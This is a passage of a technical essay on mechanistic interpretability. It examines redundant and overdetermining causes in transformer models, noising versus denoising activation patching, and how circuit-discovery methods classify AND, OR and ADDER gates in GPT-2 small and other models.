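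A careful enough measurement could in principle detect an effect of 0.018, but the effect shrinks quickly as the curve gets steeper. If B = σ(16s − 8), removing one neuron lowers B by only 0.0003, while removing both still lowers it by 0.999. Gradient-based methods do even worse, because the slope of the original curve is about 0.00005 when both neurons are active.

The problem remains even without the thresholds that Mueller mentions in his reply. A ranking by single effects would place an unrelated component with an additive share of 0.02 above both neurons, although the two neurons together control almost all of B. Small single effects help only if researchers can tell which of them come from components that have a large effect together.

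A measure that levels off can also make it harder to recognise causes that are not redundant. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this by planting invented words in the training data of a model that classifies what a speaker wants. One word decided a category alone, two were interchangeable, and another two worked only together. The Möbius terms showed the expected pattern in every test item with interchangeable words, but in only 35% to 38% of those with the single decisive word and 3% to 6% of those with words that worked together. The decisive word raised the probability to 1, within the computer's numerical precision, which made it impossible to separate the word's own effect from its interactions. A margin has no upper limit, which is a good reason to report it alongside the probability.

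### Where redundancy can arise in a transformer

Each component adds a vector to the residual stream. Call these vectors c₁, …, cₙ, and let d be the direction that represents "Mary" over "John" in the final matrix. If the matrix were applied directly to the stream, the margin would be the sum c₁·d + … + cₙ·d, where cᵢ·d is the contribution of component i. Deleting one vector would subtract exactly its contribution from the margin. Two heads that each contributed 3 would together contribute 6, and neither could make the other redundant.

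True redundancy in a logit therefore requires a nonlinear step somewhere between the components and the logit. Transformers have several.

One nonlinear step is the normalisation just before the final matrix. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by and adds learned constants. Only the division is nonlinear. Deleting a vector from the stream changes the divisor, which rescales every other contribution.

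In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they deleted the head's output from the final stream and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They compared this change with a common estimate that keeps the divisor fixed, and found an average error of 49% of the average effect. In a version they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as expected if the direct writes add exactly.

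Normalisation is probably a weak source of redundancy for most pairs of heads. Suppose two heads each write a vector of length 1 along d, and everything else in the stream has length L at right angles to d. If we ignore the mean, the margin is proportional to s/√(s² + L²), where s is the number of heads still active. If L is 0.2, this ratio is 0.995 with both heads and 0.981 with one, so the heads are almost perfectly redundant. If L is 5, it is 0.371 with both and 0.196 with one, and the single effects add up to 94% of the joint effect. The final stream in GPT-2 small contains the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs as well as the original token vector, so two heads are unlikely to dominate it.

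The attention softmax is a more plausible source. An attention head gives each position in the text a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add to 1. With only two positions, the weight on one is σ of its score minus the other's. So σ(8s − 4) is the weight on a position whose score starts 4 below the other's and gains 8 from each of two earlier components. Once one component has brought the weight close to 1, the other can add almost nothing.

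MLP neurons can do the same. The ReLU activation function outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. It has no ceiling, so extra excitation always increases the output of an active neuron, but it is flat below zero. Suppose a neuron's input is 1 − 2s, where s is the number of active components out of two. Either component is enough to silence the neuron, so when both are active, removing just one changes nothing. Two ReLU neurons can also produce a ceiling together. Their combined output, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), is 0 when neither component is active and 1 when either or both are, so it is perfectly overdetermined when both are active. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function of similar shape.

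Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general limit on the interaction between a component and the routes that carry information around it, when each is switched between its values on two inputs. The interaction is at most the product of how far the component's output moves, how far the other routes move, and the greatest curvature of the function that turns the stream into the measured output. It is zero if that function is linear over the range of these changes, or if the two changes have separate effects that add.

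Patching from a nearly identical sentence therefore tends to make interactions small. The model's design also affects their size. Tracr, a tool that converts hand-written programs into transformer weights, stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 Tracr models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Such models are often used to test circuit-finding methods, but they are a poor test of whether a method can find redundant causes unless someone builds redundancy into them.

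### Small contributions and opposing ones

An additive contribution can still be too small to notice. Suppose a hundred components each add 0.04 to the margin and a researcher discards effects below 0.05. The researcher would discard every component, although together they add 4 to the margin. If the researcher records only which components passed, this looks the same as overdetermination, because no single removal has an effect above the threshold but removing the whole group has a large one.

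The raw measurements distinguish additive contributions from overdetermining causes. The single effects of additive contributions add up to the joint effect, which is 4 here, whereas those of overdetermining causes add up to far less than their joint effect. The comparison needs precise measurements, though, because an error of 0.01 in the same direction on each component becomes an error of 1 in the total.

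Opposing contributions cause the reverse problem. If one component adds 3 to the margin and another subtracts 3, ablating either one alone changes the margin, but ablating both together leaves it unchanged. A researcher who ablated components only in groups would miss them.

In a real model, the same heads can support the right answer or oppose it, depending on whether other heads are intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of GPT-2 small's heads on the Mary and John task with activations from sentences in which no name is repeated. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the margin by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so the model performed better than when only the circuit was replaced. Replacing only the heads outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.44. These heads therefore helped when the circuit was intact, but favoured the wrong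 name when it was not. Without the interaction of −2.52 between the two groups, replacing all the heads would have lowered the margin by 6.19.

### A test for simultaneous overdetermination

The definitions so far can be combined into a test. Before using it, a researcher has to decide what counts as a component, which effect to measure and how small a change to treat as no change. A group of causes then overdetermines the effect if it meets five conditions:

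1. All the causes are active in the clean run.
2. Each cause is sufficient without the others.
3. Removing any one of them changes the effect little.
4. Removing all of them destroys the effect.
5. These results still hold when the researcher freezes the surviving causes at their clean values.

The second condition comes from the NESS test. The fourth comes from the joint cause in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, and that definition also permits the freezing in the fifth.

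With only two causes, the second and third conditions require the same experiment, because removing one cause leaves the other alone. With more causes, a group can pass one condition and fail the other. The eleven heads that need six votes pass the third condition but fail the second, because one head's vote is not enough. The second condition also keeps idle components out of the group. The fourth rules out components that make no difference because some cause outside the group produces the answer.

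The third condition includes the word "little" because a smooth response rarely stays exactly the same when one component is removed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same allowance when it describes connections as an OR gate, in which any one input is enough. If the limit is 5% of the joint effect, the neurons in σ(8s − 4) meet the condition, because removing any one of them reduces the effect by 1.8%. The two components that each contribute 3 to the margin don't meet it when the effect is measured as the margin, because removing either one halves the effect. They do meet it when the effect is measured as the model's answer.

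Chen and colleagues checked their classification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For supposed OR gates, removing one had little effect on the output. For additive connections, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. This is good evidence that single removals have different effects in the two groups, but it does not show that each connection is sufficient on its own.

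The fifth condition excludes backups. A backup may be slightly active in the clean run and become much stronger when another component fails, so some activity in the clean run does not rule out a backup. Gong and colleagues run the freezing experiment on attention heads. If the behaviour gets worse when they hold the surviving heads at their intact outputs, those heads had been compensating.

Possible backups outside the group can respond to the damage, and so can the normalisation divisor, which Gong and colleagues hold fixed in one version of their experiment. Researchers can freeze these, but they must not freeze the steps that carry the causes' influence to the output. Freezing B in the logistic example would preserve the effect even after both neurons were removed.

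Because the same components can combine differently on different sentences, the researcher should apply the test to each prompt before averaging. Testing ten heads this way takes roughly 40 runs per prompt, compared with 1,024 for testing every combination, but the researcher must already suspect those ten heads.

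## Telling OR from addition by intervening in both directions

Patching in both directions takes little compute and can identify candidates for overdetermination. Noising corrupts one component while the rest of the model starts out working normally. Denoising restores one component in a corrupted run, where it has to bring back the answer almost unaided. Additive causes have the same effect in both settings. Causes that are each sufficient show an effect only when denoised, and causes that need each other show one only when noised.

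### Why the two directions find different causes

In Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate, components A and B feed a third component, C, which is active if either of them is. Only C connects to the output. In the clean run, A and B are both active, so if a researcher noises one, the other keeps C active and the output doesn't change. Noising one component at a time therefore finds only C. In the corrupted run, A and B are both inactive. Denoising either one switches C on and restores the answer, as does denoising C directly, so denoising finds all three components.

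In an AND gate, C needs both A and B. Noising either one in the clean run switches C off, but denoising just one of them in the corrupted run doesn't switch C on, because the other is still inactive. Noising therefore finds all three components, while denoising finds only C.

C shows up every time because its saved activation already reflects what A and B did in the clean run, so restoring it is enough even when A and B are corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe a set of components that passes a denoising test as a cross-section of the circuit. Such a set can restore the behaviour without including the earlier stages.

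The two effects are related by simple algebra. Let f(A, B) be the measure when both components have their clean activations, f(A) or f(B) the measure when only one does, and f(0) the measure when neither does. Noising A lowers the measure by f(A, B) − f(B), and denoising A raises it by f(A) − f(0). The denoising effect minus the noising effect is

f(A) + f(B) − f(A, B) − f(0)

which is the interaction I(A, B) defined earlier. For the two neurons that feed σ(8s − 4), denoising one has an effect of 0.964 and noising one has an effect of 0.018. The difference is 0.946, the same interaction that we found by removing both neurons together.

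In a larger network, the difference is the interaction between A and everything else that the change of prompt affects, taken as one group. Measuring it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 288 patched runs, while noising every pair would take 10,296. However, a large difference shows only that A overlaps with something, without identifying what.

### How automated searches lose part of an OR gate

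Most programs that search for circuits use noising. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, one of the best known. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the activation carried by each edge in turn with its value on a corrupted prompt. It then uses the KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. If the original probabilities are p and the new ones are q, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the vocabulary, which is 0 when p and q are identical.

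If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge and moves on to the next. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a date with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

Conmy and colleagues also built a small transformer with an OR gate. Two attention heads each output 1, and an MLP turns their outputs x and y into 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). The result is 1 if either or both heads are on, and 0 if neither is. When ACDC tested the first head, the second kept the result at 1, so ACDC deleted the first. Testing the second head then lowered the result to 0, so ACDC kept it. The finished circuit contained only one of the two heads, and the order of the tests determined which one.

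Conmy and colleagues tried two other methods on the same gate. Head importance scoring, which ranks components by the slope of the output, found neither head because the formula is flat at x + y = 2, the value when both heads are on. Subnetwork probing, which learns a mask of which components to keep, found one head along with several parts that play no role in the gate. They thought the problem had many easy fixes, and that explaining real language models was more urgent than fixing a toy.

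### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues generalized from these examples to three types of gate. They call the component at the end of an edge the receiver and the components that feed it the senders. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are intact. In an OR gate, one intact sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, removing each sender substantially weakens the receiver, and removing all of them deactivates it.

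Their first corollary extends the asymmetry that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. Noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, whereas denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. The proof assumes that the receiver connects directly to the output, because gates in between would make the effects hard to separate.

The second corollary is that the smallest maximally faithful circuit contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and just one edge from each OR gate, since a second OR edge would make the circuit larger without improving its output. Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing the circuit from the model and measuring how much performance drops. By that measure, the smallest complete circuit contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate, because an OR gate still works if one of its edges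 stays in the model, while removing a single edge disables an AND gate.

A circuit can be complete in this sense and still omit a component that matters. Suppose an AND gate and an OR gate, each with two senders, both feed an ADDER gate. All six edges in this structure are causes, but the smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete circuit each contain only five.

Chen and colleagues then worked out what each of three kinds of search would recover. Greedy searches such as ACDC test edges one at a time and never restore an edge they have deleted. Linear estimation approximates the effect of every edge from the slope of the output. Learned masks adjust all the edges together, trading faithfulness against size.

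| Direction | Search | AND edges | OR edges | ADDER edges | Faithful? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Greedy | All | Some | All | Yes | No |
| Noising | Linear estimation | All | None | All | No | No |
| Noising | Learned mask | All | Some | All | Yes | No |
| Denoising | Greedy | Some | All | All | No | Yes |
| Denoising | Linear estimation | None | All | All | No | No |
| Denoising | Learned mask | Some | All | All | No | Yes |

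They checked the table on a one-layer transformer with two heads. Let s be the sum of the heads' outputs. For the AND gate, each head outputs 1 and the next layer computes ReLU(s − 1). For the OR gate, the next layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), as in the toy model of Conmy and colleagues. For the ADDER gate, one head outputs 1, the other outputs 1.5, and the next layer computes ReLU(s). The result is 2.5 with both heads, 1 or 1.5 with one, and 0 with neither.

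These formulas also explain why linear estimation misses some edges. In noising, the method uses the slope at the clean run, where s = 2. The AND formula has a slope of 1 there and the OR formula has a slope of 0, so the method detects both AND edges and neither OR edge. In denoising, it uses the slope at the corrupted run, where s = 0. The AND slope there is 0 and the OR slope is 1, so it detects both OR edges and neither AND edge.

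Greedy searches and learned masks do better because they can remove one OR sender, which makes the other necessary. Which OR edge survives depends on the order of the tests in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in a learned mask.

### Sorting the edges of GPT-2 small

The first corollary makes it possible to classify edges by running the same search once with noising and once with denoising, then comparing the two circuits. An edge that appears only in the noising circuit is an AND edge, one that appears only in the denoising circuit is an OR edge, and one that appears in both is an ADDER edge.

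Chen and colleagues also combine the two directions in a single search. In ACDC, they add the rise in divergence from noising an edge to the rise from denoising it, and delete the edge only if the total is below the threshold. In EAP, which estimates effects linearly, they add the two estimates. EdgePruning learns a mask, and training one mask for both goals can make the gradients interfere, so they train two masks and average them.

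The experiments used GPT-2 small on three tasks. One was the Mary and John task. In another, the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and the corrupted prompt changes 1517 to 1501. The third tests agreement. After "Many girls insulted", the model should continue with "themselves", and the corrupted prompt has "girl" instead of "girls". The circuits ranged from 100 to 5,000 edges.

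On every task, cutting out a combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than cutting out a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was widest for EAP, the method that should miss every OR edge when it relies on noising. Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits overall and clearly more faithful for EAP. Circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful. This pattern matches the table's predictions. The difference between EAP and the other methods is the most convincing part, because a general improvement in the search would not obviously favour EAP's linear estimation.

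The combined circuits were also more stable. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges that differed between each pair of circuits. For EdgePruning on the Mary and John task, pairs of 100-edge noising circuits differed on an average of 8.4 more edges than pairs of combined circuits. At 5,000 edges, this gap was 509.5 edges. The gaps at these two sizes were 3.4 and 127 for ACDC, and 0.6 and 14.5 for EAP.

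Most of this growth comes from the size of the circuits, though Chen and colleagues attribute it to the larger number of OR gates in bigger circuits. Two circuits of 5,000 edges can disagree on as many as 10,000, so a difference of 509.5 is about 5% of the maximum, compared with 4% at 100 edges. For ACDC the share falls slightly, from 1.7% to 1.3%. Averaging two masks would also make EdgePruning steadier even if the model contained no OR gates.

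The edges they sorted with ACDC on the Mary and John task make more sense than expected by chance. Earlier work had identified what many of the heads do. Previous token heads carry information forward by one position, duplicate token heads detect repeated names, and induction heads continue earlier patterns. S-inhibition heads steer the model away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the other name to the output.

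AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. OR gates also tended to span the fewest layers. The three name mover heads met at the output in an ADDER gate, as we would expect, since they write directly into the residual stream.

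Replacing whole gates showed that ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, while AND and OR gates contributed similar, smaller amounts. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's observation that most patching effects add up when measured in logits. However, an edge counts as ADDER only if it has a large enough effect in both directions, and strong edges are more likely than weak ones to pass both tests. Some of the difference may therefore come from how edges are classified.

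The mix of gates depended heavily on the search method. ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP and EdgePruning returned far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning also returned few AND edges. The model was the same each time, so none of these proportions can be used to estimate how common OR gates are in GPT-2 small.

### What an OR label proves

The sorting rule compares two lists of edges, and each list depends on a threshold. Suppose an additive edge has an effect of 0.3 in both directions. If the researcher keeps edges above 0.2 when denoising and above 0.4 when noising, this edge appears only in the denoising circuit, and the rule mislabels it as OR.

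Chen and colleagues recognise the problem and measure it with a misalignment score, which uses the effects of removing one edge and then two. They compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Many additive edges were mistaken for AND edges when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and for OR edges when it was much larger. The scores were acceptable when the circuits were about the same size, so they kept the sizes equal in their other experiments.

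Giving both circuits the same number of edges causes a different problem, because the number found only by noising must then equal the number found only by denoising. The rule therefore yields as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model is like. If a model had a thousand OR edges and no AND edges, a correct denoising circuit would be far larger than a correct noising circuit, and forcing them to the same size would either drop real edges or add irrelevant ones.

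The measure can also make addition look like a gate. Suppose three heads each add 3 to the margin, only two answers are possible, and the rest of the model contributes −4 or −5. The last two columns of the table give the KL divergence after patching one head in each direction.

| Rest of the model | Margin with 3, 2, 1 and 0 clean heads | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5, 2, −1, −4 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
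| −5 | 4, 1, −2, −5 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.2 in both directions, the heads count as an OR gate in the first row and an AND gate in the second, although they do the same thing in both. No head in the first row is sufficient on its own, as an OR gate requires, because one clean head leaves the margin at −1 and the answer wrong. Every effect on the margin is 3, so the heads are clearly additive.

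Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability starts. They trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Chen and colleagues sorted their edges by KL divergence, so at least some of their OR gates could be sums whose measured effects differ depending on where the intervention starts.

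Denoising also measures divergence from the corrupted prediction. An edge passes if restoring it moves the prediction far enough, even if this doesn't recover the right answer. An OR label therefore doesn't guarantee that the sender is even close to sufficient.

Contributions that really level off are harder to classify, since a sum capped at a low enough value is an OR gate. For inputs of 0 or more, the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) adds x and y and stops at 1. If each head outputs 1, either one produces the full result. If each outputs 0.6, the result is 1 with both heads and 0.6 with one, so noising one head has an effect of 0.4 and denoising one has an effect of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, only the denoising effect counts, so the heads are classified as an OR gate even though neither can produce the full result alone. Researchers should therefore report how much of the clean behaviour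 each sender restores, because the label doesn't show this.

Preemption can also produce an OR label. Suppose head A produces the answer and a backup head, B, is inactive unless A fails. Noising A doesn't change the answer because B takes over, and denoising A restores the answer. A therefore looks like one of two sufficient causes, although only A produced the answer in the clean run.

If B was completely inactive in the clean run, denoising its output does not reveal it, because the saved activation is an inactive one. But denoising can find the connections that lead into B. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run may give B the information it needs while A is not suppressing it, and B then produces the answer. Noising the same connection in the clean run has no effect, because B was inactive. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in the Mary and John task include connections of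 this kind, from several S-inhibition heads to a backup name mover head. They describe the senders in OR gates as backups or as interchangeable, and the sorting rule does not distinguish between the two.

The evidence for simultaneous overdetermination is stronger when the saved output of either component restores the full answer by itself and noising either one alone leaves the answer intact. In that case, each saved activation was strong enough in the clean run to produce the answer, so neither component was a backup that became active only when the other failed. The researcher still has to noise both together and freeze possible backups, as the five-part test requires.

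Noising and denoising one component at a time can both miss some overdetermination. In the earlier example of ten heads in two groups of five, either group is enough, but only if all five of its heads are intact. Noising one head leaves the other group intact, and denoising one head leaves both groups incomplete. Neither has any effect, so testing the heads one at a time finds none of the ten.

A greedy search finds some of them but gives them misleading labels. Suppose the ten heads feed one receiver and the search tests the first group first. In noising, it deletes the whole first group and keeps all of the second. In denoising, it keeps only the last head it tests in each group, the one that completes the group. The last head of the second group appears in both circuits and is labeled ADDER, while the other four heads in that group are labeled AND. The last head of the first group is labeled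 OR, and the other four heads in that group appear in neither circuit. The search therefore sorts the ten heads into four categories even though they play identical roles.

### Components that work against the answer

In all three gates, keeping more senders never weakens the receiver. Real models also contain components that make the right answer less likely, including some heads in the Mary and John circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda call these an unsolved problem for judging circuits, because a circuit that leaves them out can appear to recover more than the model's full performance.

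Searches often leave out opposing heads. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on this circuit with the logit difference as its measure, it did not recover them. With KL divergence, which counts a change in either direction, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds.

The sorting rule can classify an opposing component that simply subtracts. Suppose one sender adds 3 and another subtracts 1. Changing either sender has an effect in both directions, so both count as ADDER if the threshold is low enough. The label is reasonable, but it does not show that one sender works against the other.

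Nonlinear opposition does not fit the three gates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR, in which the receiver is active when exactly one sender is, but they say their three labels cover every edge in the two circuits. The labels do cover every edge, because each one must appear in one circuit, the other or both, but that does not make the labels correct. The table below applies the rule to receivers that are either on (1) or off (0).

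| The receiver is on when | Neither sender is clean | Only A is clean | Only B is clean | Both are clean | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one sender is active (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ADDER | ADDER |
| Neither sender is active | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | OR | OR |
| A is active and B is not | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | OR | AND |

In the second row, either sender alone can switch the receiver off, so the OR label correctly identifies redundant suppressors. In the last row, B blocks A. Denoising A switches the receiver on because B is absent from the corrupted run, so A gets an OR label even though no other component can switch the receiver on. Noising B in the clean run also switches the receiver on, so B gets an AND label even though it prevents the effect. Measuring the receiver in all four states and keeping the sign of each change would distinguish these cases.

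## Group interventions in trained models

If denoising a component has an effect but noising it does not, the component is only a candidate for overdetermination. To find out how such components combine, researchers have to change several at once and compare the joint effect with the individual effects. They have done this with attention heads, MLP layers and neurons. Earlier evidence came mostly from measuring each component's contribution without removing anything.

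### Contributions that add up to a fact

Mueller's claim that parallel causes generally add had some support when he made it. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) had studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote the facts by hand and kept those for which the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits.

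Their main tool was direct logit attribution, which applies the model's final matrix to one component's output to find how much that component adds to each word's logit. They also split each head's contribution among the prompt words it came from.

"Summing Up the Facts" identifies four mechanisms that help a model complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy". Subject heads draw mainly on "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, including irrelevant ones. Relation heads draw mainly on "country" and promote many countries without favouring Italy. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers also promote many countries. The model answers "Italy" because Italy is promoted both as a fact about the Colosseum and as a country. A head was classed as a subject head if, on average, the subject words supplied more than ten times as much of its contribution as the relation words did, and as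 a relation head if the reverse was true.

Chughtai and colleagues call such a process additive if several components each directly raise the logit of the right answer, their outputs differ in kind, and together they favour the right answer even if none of them ranks it first. Their example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the logit for "false" always receives 1.5.

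For the number 12, the margin is 0.5, and removing either circuit lowers it to −0.5, so the answer needs both. If the constant were only 0.5, either circuit would be enough for "true", though the model would also wrongly accept 4 and 9. Additive contributions like these can therefore overdetermine an answer.

The study is weaker evidence against overdetermination than it first appears. Direct logit attribution measures the terms of a sum, which add up regardless of what the components do, apart from normalisation. It cannot detect two heads that saturate a third component earlier in the model. The definition of additivity also deliberately excludes identical components, so two heads that both wrote "Italy" strongly enough to decide the answer would not count as additive, although they would be an obvious case of overdetermination. The finding that most of the mechanisms could not do the task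 alone is more relevant.

Chughtai and colleagues also patched the most important relation heads at the same time. Performance did not fall on average, and they concluded that these heads do not depend on the subject. A null result like this could also mean that other heads compensated, but the relation heads' direct contributions, measured separately, hardly changed from one subject to another, which supports the conclusion. Chughtai and colleagues add that the conclusion may be less true of larger models.

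Models usually have several induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came next. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) asked why there is more than one and how they depend on each other. They clamped sets of activations throughout training and identified three subcircuits whose interaction causes induction heads to form.

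That finding shows that the heads depend on all three subcircuits to form. The finished model could still be redundant, because two heads might need the same subcircuit to develop but each be sufficient for copying once formed.

Later experiments changed this picture by measuring removals, whose effects can depart a long way from addition because later components respond to the loss.

### Redundant information is not a redundant cause

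Earlier research found a different kind of redundancy in transformers. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) classed 85% of the neurons in BERT and XLNet as redundant and found that at least 92% were unnecessary for a given downstream task. Its method for adapting the models to new tasks kept 97% of their performance with at most 10% of the neurons.

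In a feature-based method, a new classifier takes the model's activations as its input. If the classifier does well with a tenth of the neurons, the rest add little information it needs, but this does not show which neurons the original model relies on. Suppose two neurons both encode that a text is about France, but later layers take input only from the first. The classifier could still do well using the second, even though that neuron has no effect on the model's own behaviour.

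Neurons can carry the same information without being redundant as causes, and they can also be redundant as causes when they carry different information. Mueller's detectors for geographical and political terms are an example of the second case, because on some questions either would be enough to trigger the prediction of a country.

Removing a group from the model itself tests for overdetermination more directly, but only if the members of the group are alternatives to one another. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied learned features in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Many features responded to one particular name when it was the right answer. Removing 15 of them together lowered the average margin only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly.

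Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways, but the experiment is weak evidence of redundancy because the features supported different names. When the answer is "Mary", removing the features for "Tom" and "Jane" removes no support for that answer, so on any one prompt the experiment is close to a single ablation.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

The most thorough test of whether effects add is in Ömer Tekin Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, which started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Qwen3-32B answered a Lion King riddle with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. Yavuz asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether other neurons could have the same effect.

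For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and measured the margin for all 4,096 subsets. Six of the neurons had the largest measured effects, and the other six came from a ranking based on the slope of the margin. All the interventions were at the last token of the prompt.

The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten two-option questions about capitals. Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effects were almost perfectly additive, since the sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of zeroing each subset with an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 1.00. No pair of neurons interacted by more than the chosen threshold. Ten further questions gave nearly the same result.

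In eight of the ten original questions, two disjoint subsets of neurons each had more than half of the full group's effect. Redundancy could explain this, but so could a nearly additive group in which the remaining neurons have a small opposing effect or the combined effects deviate slightly from additivity.

The group passed every usual check, yet Yavuz found no sign that it carried information specific to the question. Replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions left the margin unchanged. The activations typically varied by only 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the answer relied on regardless of which capital was asked about. The R² of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence about whether the effects of separate routes to the answer "Paris" would add.

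The second study used questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The margin was the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba", and the answer counted as flipped when the margin fell below zero.

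In each model, 10 or 11 of 20 such chains met the conditions for the experiment. The table gives the median R² and median slope across chains. The last two columns cover only chains that the full group flipped.

| Model | Full group flips the answer | R² of additive fit | Slope | Smallest subset that flips it | Disjoint subsets each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 chains | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 chains |
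| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 chains | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 chains |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 chains | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 chains |

Patching random neurons never flipped an answer. The chosen neurons worked almost equally well on rephrased versions of the same question but had little effect on other chains, so this time they were tied to the content. But patching them from a different chain's two-step question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, so part of the effect came from disrupting the old answer.

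The slopes mean that a subset's joint effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' single effects. Yet only 22 of the 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the detection threshold. This threshold was at least three times the numerical noise, which reached 0.5 logits in some models, so interactions of up to 1.5 logits could go undetected in those models. Much smaller interactions can add up to a 20% shortfall. For example, if 12 single effects add up to 10 logits and the joint effect is 8, spreading the difference evenly over the 66 pairs gives each an interaction of only −0.03 logits.

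### What the disjoint flips show

The last column of that table shows that in 17 of 28 chains, either of two separate subsets of neurons, patched in from another question, is enough to make the model prefer "Simba". This is not evidence of overdetermination in those chains, because the original answer was "Scar" and none of these neurons had the activations that produced the flip in the unmodified run.

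In the bottle example, the clean run corresponds to a bottle that nobody has hit. Either Suzy's throw or Billy's would break it, but this does not mean that two things were keeping it intact.

If anything, the flips are evidence against overdetermination of the original answer. If each subset were enough to produce "Scar", the model should still have given that answer when only one subset was replaced, but replacing either one changed the answer. This evidence is inconclusive because patching also adds support for the new answer. Patching the full group lowered the original answer's logit by a median of 3.7 and raised the new answer's by 4.1. The added support for "Simba" could have outweighed support for "Scar" that was still intact.

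The new answer is a better candidate for simultaneous overdetermination. When Yavuz patched all 12 neurons, both subsets favoured "Simba", and either would have been enough alone. Restoring one subset to its original values would probably leave the answer at "Simba". This resembles the example of the two rocks, except that the experimenter introduced both causes.

What the slopes mean also depends on which answer we treat as the effect. Once some neurons favour "Simba", the others add less, so the causes of the new answer are mildly redundant. If we instead treat the interventions as removing support for "Scar", the same results show a negative interaction, which is the opposite of what overdetermination would produce.

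Disjoint flips were much more common when the model's confidence was low, occurring in 13 of the 15 chains with a clean margin below 4 and in 4 of the 13 with a higher one. This pattern is expected if the neurons' effects simply add. Suppose each of 12 neurons shifts the margin by 1. If the clean margin is 4.5, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 6.5, a flip takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two.

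Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen3-1.7B results and calls the pattern exploratory. The low-margin and high-margin chains also contain different questions, which could explain some of the difference. The study is small, has a single author, and uses models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by their margins and did not check the text the model would generate. On the Lion King question, Yavuz did check the generated text for four subsets of Qwen3-1.7B neurons, but all four contained the same two neurons.

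How the neurons were chosen matters more for overdetermination. Both rankings place neurons with individual effects higher, so a redundant neuron, whose individual effect and slope can both be close to zero, would probably not be among the 12 chosen. Even a search of every subset of those 12 would then miss it.

### Overlap in the Mary and John circuit

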